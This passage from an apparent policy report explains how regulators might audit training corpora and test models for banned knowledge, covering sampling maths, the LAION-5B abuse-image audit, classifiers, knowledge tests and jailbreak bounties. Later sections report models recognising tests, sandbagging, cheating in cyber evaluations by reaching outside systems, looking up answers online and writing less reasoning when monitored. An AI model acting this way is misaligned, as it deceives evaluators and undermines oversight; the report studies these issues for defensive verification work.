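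An inspector who finds no listed items can use the same formula to set an upper limit on their prevalence. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a random sample of 4,000 items contains no listed items, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that the prevalence is below 3/4,000, or 0.075 per cent. At any higher prevalence, a clean sample of that size would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

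| Prevalence of listed items | Chance that 4,000 items include at least one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 3,000 |
| 0.075% | 95% | 4,000 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 3.9% | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.4% | 3 million |

Two readers would need 300,000 hours to read three million items, or about 170 working years. Even the limit of 0.075 per cent would allow 7.5 million listed documents in a corpus of 10 billion.

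Readers' mistakes weaken the result further. If they recognise only 80 per cent of listed items, the chance of catching a prevalence of 0.075 per cent falls from 95 to 91 per cent, and the upper limit on prevalence after a clean sample rises to about 0.094 per cent. The estimate is also imprecise when readers do find listed items. Finding three in a sample of 4,000 gives an estimated prevalence of 0.075 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.22 per cent, so an inspector could not tell whether the developer had kept to a permitted rate of 0.1 per cent.

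Rare content can still matter, because 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion could be most of the literature on a narrow laboratory technique. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues' study of data filtering, used 15,231 scientific papers as stand-ins for dangerous biological knowledge. If a corpus contained all of those papers and a billion other documents, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have only a 6 per cent chance of including any of the papers.

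### The LAION-5B audit

In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, searched for a very rare kind of content, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), in the public dataset LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION describes the dataset as having more than 5.85 billion entries. Each entry contains a link to an image, a caption and some automatically generated scores, and developers download the images themselves. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the dataset. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that LAION-5B included links to CSAM.

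The researchers did not draw a random sample. Thiel explained their procedure in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023):

1. An outside party sent the researchers some entries that it considered suspicious. They submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse images, and got no matches.
2. They selected the entries most likely to be illegal, using keywords and LAION's own score for unsafe images, and submitted those to PhotoDNA.
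3. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully view the images and weed out errors.
4. They used the confirmed images to find entries with similar content, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
5. They ran a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
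6. They compared fingerprints already stored in LAION-5B with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that they found 27 PhotoDNA matches in the first segment of one part of the dataset. By the end, they had found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

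The confirmed images made up about one entry in 5.8 million. A random sample would have needed about 17.4 million entries for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 4,000 would have had a 0.07 per cent chance. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking 17.4 million images would have taken 40 days. The researchers examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Their targeted search found about 180 times as many confirmed images as the five or six expected in a random sample of that size.

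About 30 per cent of the links the researchers checked no longer worked, so they could not see what earlier developers had downloaded. This is another reason to make developers keep their data. Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what his team found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it compared the whole dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection groups and additional fingerprints from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, and calls this a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to those groups. The bound doesn't cover images that nobody had reported, so it doesn't refute Thiel's guess.

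LAION's results also show how much stratification can help. The vast majority of matches had an "unsafe" score above 0.99 out of 1. About 176 million entries scored above 0.45. If all 1,008 confirmed images were in that group, a random sample from it would have needed about 520,000 entries instead of 17.4 million. An inspector can stratify by the developer's filter scores in the same way.

LAION had filtered the data before its first release, but Thiel said some of its keywords made little sense, since people who post abuse images don't label them "underaged". He thought LAION could have removed all known abuse images if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION now recommends that developers use these organisations' fingerprint lists of known abuse images. The lists have gaps and can produce false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash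 Functions* found that PhotoDNA sometimes gives nearly the same fingerprint to two different images, and that a similar Apple system often fails to match altered copies of the same image. A regulator checking for pathogen data or behavioural economics would also have to build its own list first.

Publishing a cleaned version of a dataset can reveal what was removed, because anyone who has the old version can compare the two. When LAION removed illegal links from LAION-5B, it reduced this risk by also removing tens of millions of other entries. An inspector who orders a developer to clean a public dataset should require the same precaution.

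Even 1,008 images among billions could matter, because possessing them can be a crime. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, also warned that repeated copies could reinforce images of specific victims. It noted that a model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity without having seen abuse images, though it thought the images probably had some additional influence. The dataset's contents also don't show exactly what a particular model was trained on. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before using it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

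### Screening the whole corpus

A classifier can score every document, which no human reader could do, but it produces many false alarms when listed content is rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 10,000 are listed. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the listed documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would flag 9,500 listed documents and about one million others.

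| | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 998,990,010 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents are listed. A regulator that counted flags would accuse the developer of using a million banned documents. If it ordered the developer to delete everything flagged, the developer would delete about 105 harmless documents for each listed one.

The regulator can reduce the number by running a slower, more accurate model on only the flagged documents. If this model recognises 95 per cent of the listed documents and wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the others, 9,025 listed and about 10,000 harmless documents remain. Two people could read all of them in about 1,900 hours. The second model will probably have a higher error rate than usual, because documents that one classifier misclassifies tend to be difficult for another.

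An inspector can prove a breach without reading every flagged document. A random sample of 320 documents from the original million flagged has a 95 per cent chance of including a listed one. A sample from the whole corpus would need 300,000 documents for the same chance. To estimate how many flagged documents are listed, the inspector can read a larger sample and multiply the share that is listed by the number flagged.

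The 500 missed documents are harder to find. The inspector can rank the unflagged documents by score and sample those just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. If 300 of the 500 were among the million highest-ranked unflagged documents, a random sample of 10,000 from that million would probably include about three. Finding many more would show that the classifier misses more than its developer reported, or that the threshold is too high.

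Screening is much better at proving that a developer broke the rules than that it obeyed them. Sampling near the threshold can't rule out misses elsewhere. Another 998 million documents have low scores, and even if a random sample of 4,000 of them contained no listed documents, the whole group could still contain up to about 750,000. The inspector therefore also has to test the classifier on known listed documents in many formats and languages.

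### Errors and costs in practice

Most of the documents that a real classifier flags can be false alarms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used an existing safety classifier to rate documents on a six-level scale from safe to severe, covering 1.15 trillion tokens from the data mix used for Olmo 3. Claude Opus 4.6 then re-rated 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe. It agreed on only 2.7 per cent and considered 61 per cent benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and website registration records.

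Claude's ratings may also contain errors, so 2.7 per cent measures agreement between two models. Because the researchers re-rated only documents that the classifier had put in the top three levels, they don't know how many harmful documents it had put in the bottom three, which is the figure a regulator would need most.

Screening was cheap, taking about 579 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). At the same rate, screening the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in Beam's final mixture would take about 6,900 GPU-hours, or about $21,000 at $3 an hour. The real figure would be somewhat higher because the researchers scored repeated documents in their corpus only once.

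Running a large language model on every document takes far more computing time. The same researchers estimated how many GPU-hours different models would need to write short comments on 102 million documents, each cut to at most 1,920 tokens. Their estimates ranged from 10,800 GPU-hours with gpt-oss-120b to 1.7 million with Kimi K2.5. At those rates, checking the million flagged documents in the example above would take about 110 to 17,000 GPU-hours, and checking all one billion documents would take about a thousand times as long. A yes-or-no answer would take less computing time than a comment, but it still makes sense to use the large model only in the second stage.

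Searching for a list of suspicious terms takes even less computation than running a classifier. *Deep Ignorance* drew 6,178 terms from its 15,231 papers, keeping a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences. The list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a test. However, only 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets, and this fell to 44 per cent when the test included web pages. The published figures imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless documents in both tests. Its terms included "viral assembly" and "immune complexes", which also appear in ordinary biology. The list would flag a much smaller share of a general web crawl, but it is suitable only as a first stage.

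When the regulator has copies of the listed documents, it can search the data for their exact words. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 46 terabytes of internet text that lets users count or retrieve any string of characters within seconds. Indexing took 50 days on one server and would have taken 19 hours on 75 servers. The index was 44 per cent as large as the text. At the same rate, one server would take about 60 days to build a similar index of the 55 terabytes in Beam's final text mixture.

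Xu and colleagues used their index to look for test questions that had leaked into training data. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and measured the share that appeared in the corpus. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its strings appeared and "suspicious" if between 20 and 80 per cent did. An inspector could check listed articles the same way. Searching for 20 strings from each of 10,000 articles would take less than five days at two seconds a search. This would find copies and long extracts anywhere in the corpus, but not paraphrases.

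AI agents can help an inspector decide where to look. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an agent that audits Slovak web text. It can search the corpus, draw samples that meet chosen conditions, and write and evaluate detectors for the faults it finds, but it can't change the data. It produces tests that people can rerun on later versions of the corpus. An inspector could keep such tests secret and use them on data from several developers. However, an agent that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

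### Which violations a sample reveals

Random sampling works well for detecting whether a developer skipped a filter, and the inspector may not have to read any documents. If the developer ran its saved filter on the whole corpus, running the same filter on 100,000 random documents from the final data should flag none. Suppose the filter normally removes 0.59 per cent of documents. If the developer never used it, about 590 of the 100,000 would be flagged. If the developer skipped just 1 per cent of the corpus, about six would be expected, and the chance of seeing at least one would still exceed 99 per cent. People would still need to read documents to judge whether the filter was any good.

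In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled 11 public collections of Chinese text, extracted common words and phrases, and had a model sort these into categories such as pornography and gambling. The share of unwanted phrases varied widely, from 83 per cent of the total in the worst collection and 25 per cent in the next to less than 1 per cent in the five cleanest. In one test, using a 0.25 per cent sample was 148 times faster than a full scan, and the category totals were off by only about 4 per cent.

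However, the sample recovered only 77 per cent of the phrases in the full scan, so it was much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. The model also misclassified 2.7 per cent of phrases when tested, so some of the 0.5 per cent it found in the cleanest collection may be mistakes.

A random sample will usually expose a large banned source. If a website supplied 10 million of 10 billion documents, a sample of 4,000 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of its pages. If the website supplied only 10,000 documents, the chance would be 0.4 per cent. The inspector should therefore search the stored web addresses for banned sites before drawing any sample. The search will find even a single page unless the developer deleted its address or obtained a copy elsewhere.

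A small, deliberate addition is much harder to catch. Suppose a developer hides 10,000 research articles of 10,000 tokens each in a corpus of 10 billion documents and 23.8 trillion training tokens. An inspector would need to sample three million documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the articles. Sampling passages from random positions in the text would reduce this to about 710,000 passages, because the articles are longer than the average document. If the developer had repeated each article ten times so that the model learned it better, about 71,000 passages would be enough. That is still a lot to read, so the inspector should run a classifier on the passages first.

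The developer could also disguise the articles, for example by storing them in encoded form and having the training program decode them as it loads the data. The inspector can counter this by sampling the text that the program feeds to the model instead of the stored files. Rewording is harder to detect because the text looks normal at every stage. Zhang and colleagues give an everyday example from Chinese websites, where "old driver" can mean someone who knows where to find pornography. A reader who didn't know the expression would mark the passage as harmless.

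## Testing the model for excluded knowledge

Banned articles that a random sample misses may still have affected the model, and the regulator can look for those effects by testing the finished model. In a knowledge test, the regulator asks the model questions about listed content and compares its score with that of a model that was never trained on the content. The test measures the model's knowledge, but whether a high score also proves a training violation is a separate question.

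Skladany proposes that governments jailbreak models to check for excluded knowledge. A regulator with legal powers can usually get better evidence with less effort, though jailbreaking is the obvious method for someone who has only the public chatbot.

### Writing the questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used question sets for years to measure models' scientific knowledge. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain how AISI staff write them. The staff prefer open-ended questions because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options. Each question comes with guidance on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the staff revise any that are ambiguous, usually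 over two or three rounds.

The AISI staff avoid questions whose answers a model could have memorised, since they want to know whether it can handle new problems. A regulator looking for traces of listed documents needs questions that a model is unlikely to answer correctly unless it was trained on those documents. "What is loss aversion?" is useless for this purpose because the answer is in any encyclopaedia. A question about the exact ratio of losses to gains in the third experiment of a listed article is much better, provided that few other texts repeat the figure. The regulator can search the developer's permitted data for each answer and drop the questions whose answers appear there.

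Such questions can miss what a model has learned, because a model that read an article once may have absorbed its main finding and forgotten the figures. The regulator should write a second set that requires the model to apply the listed findings, for example by working out why a laboratory procedure failed. It should report the two scores separately, because the detailed questions test for traces of documents and the applied ones measure ability. For behavioural economics, the applied set would reveal little, since a model could answer most of it using what it learned from advertising and ordinary conversation.

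The questions also have to stay secret. A developer that runs the test on its own servers can read them and train the next version to get them wrong. The regulator could use each set of questions only once, or run the model on isolated computers that the developer can't monitor.

### Controls and a reference model

A low score on questions about the listed subjects may only mean that the model is weak at science. The regulator can check this with control questions of similar difficulty from related, permitted subjects. If the list covers viruses that infect humans, the controls could cover viruses that infect plants. If it covers research on loss aversion, they could cover experiments in another branch of economics.

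A high score may mean the model reasoned its way to the answers, so the regulator also needs a reference model that is known to lack the content. Olmo 3 is a possible choice because anyone can search its published training data for the listed documents. But a model from a leading company is likely to reason better than Olmo 3, and control questions correct for that only roughly. A model of the same size trained on inspected data would be a closer match, but training one is very expensive unless the model is small.

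For a cheaper comparison, the regulator could ask laboratories for recent unpublished results of the listed kind and write questions about them. No model can have read the answers, so a model's score shows how well it can do by reasoning and guessing.

Let L be a model's score on listed questions and C its score on controls, with m for the model under test and r for the reference model. The excess knowledge is

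E = (L<sub>m</sub> − L<sub>r</sub>) − (C<sub>m</sub> − C<sub>r</sub>)

Suppose the tested model gets 45 per cent of listed questions and 62 per cent of controls right, and the reference model gets 30 and 60 per cent. Then E is 15 − 2, or 13 percentage points. With 500 questions in each set, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 21.5 points, so the regulator could be fairly sure that the tested model had some extra knowledge, but not of how much it had.

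Human experts are a less useful comparison because they have read the literature. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives average expert scores of 38 per cent on its biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions. Those figures help a government judge whether a model's knowledge is dangerous, but not whether a developer excluded material from the training data.

### Refusal is not ignorance

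A model's refusal to answer a question doesn't show whether it could have answered. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report that a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but described them in detail when the researchers got past the refusal. A regulator that had counted the refusal as a wrong answer would have concluded that the model had no knowledge of the protests.

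For this reason AISI's grading instructions put refusals in a separate category, but that category also includes answers in which the model declines because it lacks the knowledge. A regulator should separate the two, because "I don't know" is some evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, unlike a refusal such as "I can't help with that."

Refusals also limit what a score can prove. Suppose a model answers 20 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses 120. It scores 10 per cent on all the questions, or 25 per cent on those it attempted. But if it knows the answer to every question it refused, it could have scored 70 per cent. Evaluators should not use results like these to certify that a model lacks the excluded knowledge.

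Rager and colleagues also developed a way to map the topics that a model refuses to discuss. A program gets the model to name sensitive topics, makes separate requests about each one to check whether the model refuses, and uses the confirmed topics to find more. They first tried it on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data list 36 kinds of request to refuse. The method found 83 per cent of them. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 77 per cent and took fewer prompts, so the method offered little advantage there. It was more useful on DeepSeek-R1, where it found politically sensitive topics that direct asking missed.

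A regulator can use a map of refusals to find the subjects where a low score is the weakest evidence that a model lacks knowledge. The map doesn't show what the model knows, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions about a subject it never learned. The researchers also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. It answered freely, but some refusals returned when they compressed its parameters to save memory. A regulator should therefore test the version that customers use.

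### Four levels of access

| Access | How the regulator gets answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat with safeguards | Jailbreaks the model when it refuses | A failed jailbreak says nothing about knowledge |
| Version without refusals | Asks directly | The developer may supply a different model from the one it sells |
| Model before post-training | Gives example questions and answers for it to continue | It lacks anything learned in post-training |
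| Permission to fine-tune | Trains the released model to answer, then asks | The extra training could teach the model something new |

Testing a model through public chat shows what an ordinary customer could obtain, but safeguards may hide some of the model's knowledge from the tester. Companies train models to refuse, run separate programs that block suspicious questions and answers, and may close the accounts of people who keep asking.

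AISI has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it has tested. In two tests about six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's biological safeguards using a publicly known weakness, while a model released later took more than seven hours and required a new attack. According to AISI, the information its jailbreaks extract is nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A successful jailbreak can therefore give a regulator a reasonable measure of a model's knowledge, but giving up after seven hours would show only that the safeguards held for that long.

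Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would avoid this problem, and government testers already get something close to that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

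Disabling a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily stop it from refusing. In December 2026 AISI published a test of whether models could break out of a restricted computer environment. The pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs even with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. A knowledge test with that many refusals would be almost worthless. The regulator should require a refusal rate, perhaps below 1 per cent, for the developer's special version.

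Before post-training, a model has usually not been trained to refuse requests. It continues text instead of following instructions, so testers show it a few solved examples before each question. This version suits a test of the pretraining data, but the test would miss any banned content the developer added later.

Permission to fine-tune is the best single form of access. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals when testers have a model's parameters. A regulator could do this to the released model, so it would not need to jailbreak the model or trust a special version from the developer. It could confirm that it had the right model by comparing a fingerprint of the parameters with one deposited at release. Fine-tuning could also add knowledge to the model, so the examples should come only from permitted subjects, and the reference model should receive the same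 training.

Fine-tuning a model during a test can add the knowledge the test is meant to detect. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. If a regulator trained a model on listed material and then found knowledge of it in the model, the result would not show whether the developer had also trained on that material.

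The regulator doesn't need a copy of the model's parameters to test it by fine-tuning. The developer can run the training on its own computers with examples the regulator supplies, as long as the regulator can verify the result. If the model is open-weight, the regulator can fine-tune it without the developer's permission. Jailbreaking is still useful when a foreign developer offers only a public chatbot and ignores the regulator's requests, or when the law also requires safeguards and the regulator wants to know whether they work.

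### Getting the most out of the model

A model that doesn't refuse may still do badly because the tester chose a poor prompt or settings. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that the best approach varies between models. Some improve a lot when the prompt includes solved examples, for example, while others are sensitive to the setting that controls how random their answers are. AISI's testers choose the examples from one set of questions, tune their approach on a second and calculate the score on an unused third. Otherwise they might find instructions that happened to suit the test questions. They must also avoid giving away the answer, which is easy to do when repeatedly rewording a question to get past a refusal.

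The regulator should disconnect the model from the internet and from any files that could contain the answers. A model that can search the web might answer every listed question without having trained on any of the articles. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. In one test, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case closer to a knowledge test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked online for the answers to a set of research questions.

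The regulator should run the test with and without written reasoning, because a model that writes out pages of working may derive an answer it never read. Requiring an immediate reply used to be a fair way to separate recall from reasoning, but the regulator can no longer assume that a quick answer came from memory. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. This is less of a problem for questions about arbitrary details, such as the number of animals in an experiment, because a model can't work those out by reasoning.

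### Scoring the answers

People can mark a few hundred long answers, but marking thousands is slow and expensive, so AISI uses a language model to mark them and compares its marks with human experts' marks. For each new kind of model, the experts usually mark 50 answers per question set. AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, and also counts a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. The values are typically between 0.75 and 0.90.

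A marker should not know whether an answer came from the tested model or the reference. Its instructions should also suit the regulator's purpose. AISI tells its marker not to be pedantic about wording, which is sensible for a question on laboratory practice. But if the question asks for a figure from a listed article, a vague answer should receive no credit, even if it is consistent with the correct figure.

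Models don't always give the same answer twice, so AISI typically collects five answers to each question and averages the marks. This makes the result for each question more reliable, but five answers to one question still cover only one fact, so 500 questions answered five times provide less evidence than 2,500 different questions. Similarly, ten questions about the same article provide less evidence than ten questions about different articles, because a model that read the article may get several right.

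### How many questions the regulator needs

Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but guessing hides small amounts of knowledge. A model that guesses on 500 four-choice questions will get 125 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 9.7

A score of 140, or 28 per cent, is about one and a half standard deviations above the average for guessing. A guesser would score at least that high about 7 per cent of the time, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the regulator couldn't conclude that the model did better than guessing. It would need to see at least 142 correct answers.

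If a model has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 28 per cent corresponds to a k of 4 per cent, or 20 learned answers out of 500. A model that had learned 20 answers would get fewer than 142 questions right more than half the time. The next table gives the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting different amounts of knowledge.

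| Expected score | Share of answers the model knows | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13.3% | 125 |
| 30% | 6.7% | 480 |
| 28% | 4% | 1,320 |
| 27% | 2.7% | 2,950 |
| 26% | 1.3% | 11,700 |

Few listed subjects could supply 11,700 good questions. Open-ended questions about precise details need far fewer, because a guess is hardly ever right. If a model without the content has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each answer, it would get five or more right out of 500 only about once in 5,800 tests. Five correct answers, a score of just 1 per cent, would therefore be strong evidence of knowledge. The regulator has to establish the guessing rate first, using the reference model or the questions about unpublished research.

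The comparison with a reference model is also more sensitive if both models answer the same questions. The regulator can then ignore questions that both get right or both get wrong, because they don't help distinguish the models. Suppose that on 500 questions the tested model alone is right on 60 and the reference model alone is right on 35, a difference of only 5 percentage points in their scores. If the two models were equally good, each of those 95 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least that favourable to the tested model would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

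A regulator that tests many subjects will get some false alarms. With 20 subjects and a 5 per cent significance threshold, it should expect one positive result even if all the model's answers are guesses. It can require stronger evidence for each subject, such as a result that guessing would produce only 0.25 per cent of the time, or repeat every positive test with new questions.

A clean result is also inconclusive. A model that scores exactly 25 per cent on 500 four-choice questions, as expected from guessing, might still have learned roughly 4 per cent of the answers. It might also have learned listed facts that the test didn't cover, especially if the questions came from the best-known articles.

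### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can hide what it knows by failing on purpose, though it can't produce knowledge it never learned. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The forum post on evaluation awareness says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

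The 96 per cent figure is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, since a model might behave well only because it suspects a test. In tests of factual knowledge, recognising the test can't supply facts the model lacks, such as the contents of the third figure in a virology paper, so correct answers are still good evidence of knowledge. Wrong answers are weaker evidence of ignorance, because the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. The figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show that the model sandbagged, since a model can consider that possibility and still answer honestly.

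By late 2025 AISI had seen no model deliberately underperform unprompted during a test. But models could do so when told to, and they could do badly on dangerous tasks while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model might lower its scores by its own choice or because people instructed it to. Under a training ban, the developer is a more obvious suspect than the model, because it has a financial reason to make the model fail the regulator's questions, and training a model to feign ignorance may be cheaper than filtering the data again.

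Clumsy sandbagging is detectable because a model that recognises the right answers and avoids them will score below chance. On a test of 500 four-choice questions, only about one guesser in 1,000 would get 95 or fewer right, so a score that low (19 per cent) would suggest that the model knew some of the answers. A model better trained to sandbag would choose at random and score about 25 per cent. The regulator might still notice that it does much worse on listed questions than the reference model, or that it fails easy ones.

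Other methods look for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning or internal activity. AISI found that classifiers trained on internal activity worked well for small models. On a larger model with a more complex task, both approaches became less accurate, partly because an honest mistake can look like a deliberate one. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its reasoning, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less when told they were being monitored, according to 凤凰网.

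Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because the model may recognize that it is being tested. The argument is strong for alignment tests, but permission to fine-tune is probably more useful for a knowledge test. The regulator can train the model to do its best on control questions, then check whether its score on listed questions also rises. If that score rises much more than the reference model's, the model probably already knew more than its earlier answers showed.

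### Who can run these tests now

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to test models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed it to test a general-purpose model itself when the developer's documents are inadequate. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, and that the Commission can interview a developer's employees or cut off access to the EU market.

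The Commission has moved cautiously so far. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after both companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in early December the Commission said it had sent only these requests and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January. Without a list of excluded content, the Commission has nothing to base a knowledge test on.

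AISI has more practical experience but less power. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report, puts its staff at about 100 and its government funding at £360 million. But AISI can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes, and it relies on developers to cooperate before a release.

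AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 with the company's cooperation. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. A statutory regulator could have delayed the release until it had finished the test.

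The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. It worked with AISI on an assessment, published in July, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. This collaboration shows that the two governments can share the cost of testing a model, and they could also share a bank of secret questions.

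### Bounties and legal cover

Skladany also proposes paying white-hat hackers to extract banned knowledge from models. Companies already pay for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak an experimental safeguard through eight levels of questions. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight, and the company paid the winners $55,000 in total.

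Large numbers of testers can find weaknesses that a small team would miss. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 unnamed models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. In 2024 AISI also offered bounties for new test designs. Such bounties might suit a regulator better, because a regulator with permission to fine-tune a model would find a good set of questions harder to obtain than a jailbreak.

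A bounty for excluded knowledge would need different terms from a bounty for jailbreaks. A hacker who gets a chatbot to discuss a forbidden subject has beaten its safeguards, but the answer may be wrong or come from a permitted source. The regulator should pay only for correct answers to questions whose answers it holds in secret, and should require the full conversation to check whether the hacker supplied the answer. If nobody claims the money, the regulator learns very little, because the prize may have been too small or the safeguards too strong.

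Both official and private testers may need legal protection. The need is clearest for child sexual abuse material, because a tester who gets a model to generate an illegal image may have committed a crime. The EU has banned AI systems that generate such material since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so authorities there will need a lawful way to find out which systems can. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can generate this material.

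A tester who extracts pathogen data might breach export controls, and one who jailbreaks a public chatbot will usually breach the developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith auditors and researchers who follow established practice. A training restriction could authorise named testers to examine a specified model for a limited time. It could require them to store any dangerous answers on the regulator's systems and share them with nobody else. It could also protect bounty hunters who register first, though for the most dangerous biological subjects a regulator would be wiser to use only vetted staff.

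## What a model's answers reveal about its training data

If a model correctly answers a third of a regulator's questions about a banned dataset, its developer may have trained it on that dataset, but the model may also have learned the answers from permitted text or inferred them. A low score is also ambiguous. Researchers have measured how much these explanations matter by training models on data they controlled, with and without the excluded content.

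### Rival explanations

| Result | Possible explanation | How the regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The developer trained on the listed documents | Search the corpus for them |
| | Permitted documents discuss the same findings | Search the corpus for the answer itself |
| | The model inferred the answer | Ask about arbitrary details that nobody could infer |
| | The model looked the answer up | Disconnect it from the internet |
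| | The model learned from another model's output | Inspect the records of model-written data |
| | The model guessed | Compare its score with a reference model's |
| Wrong answer | The developer excluded the documents | Inspect the corpus and rerun the filter |
| | The tester failed to bring out the knowledge | Fine-tune the model on permitted questions |
| | The model read the documents but learned little | Ask about permitted documents that are equally rare |
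| | The developer trained on the documents and later removed the knowledge | Inspect the training records and checkpoints |

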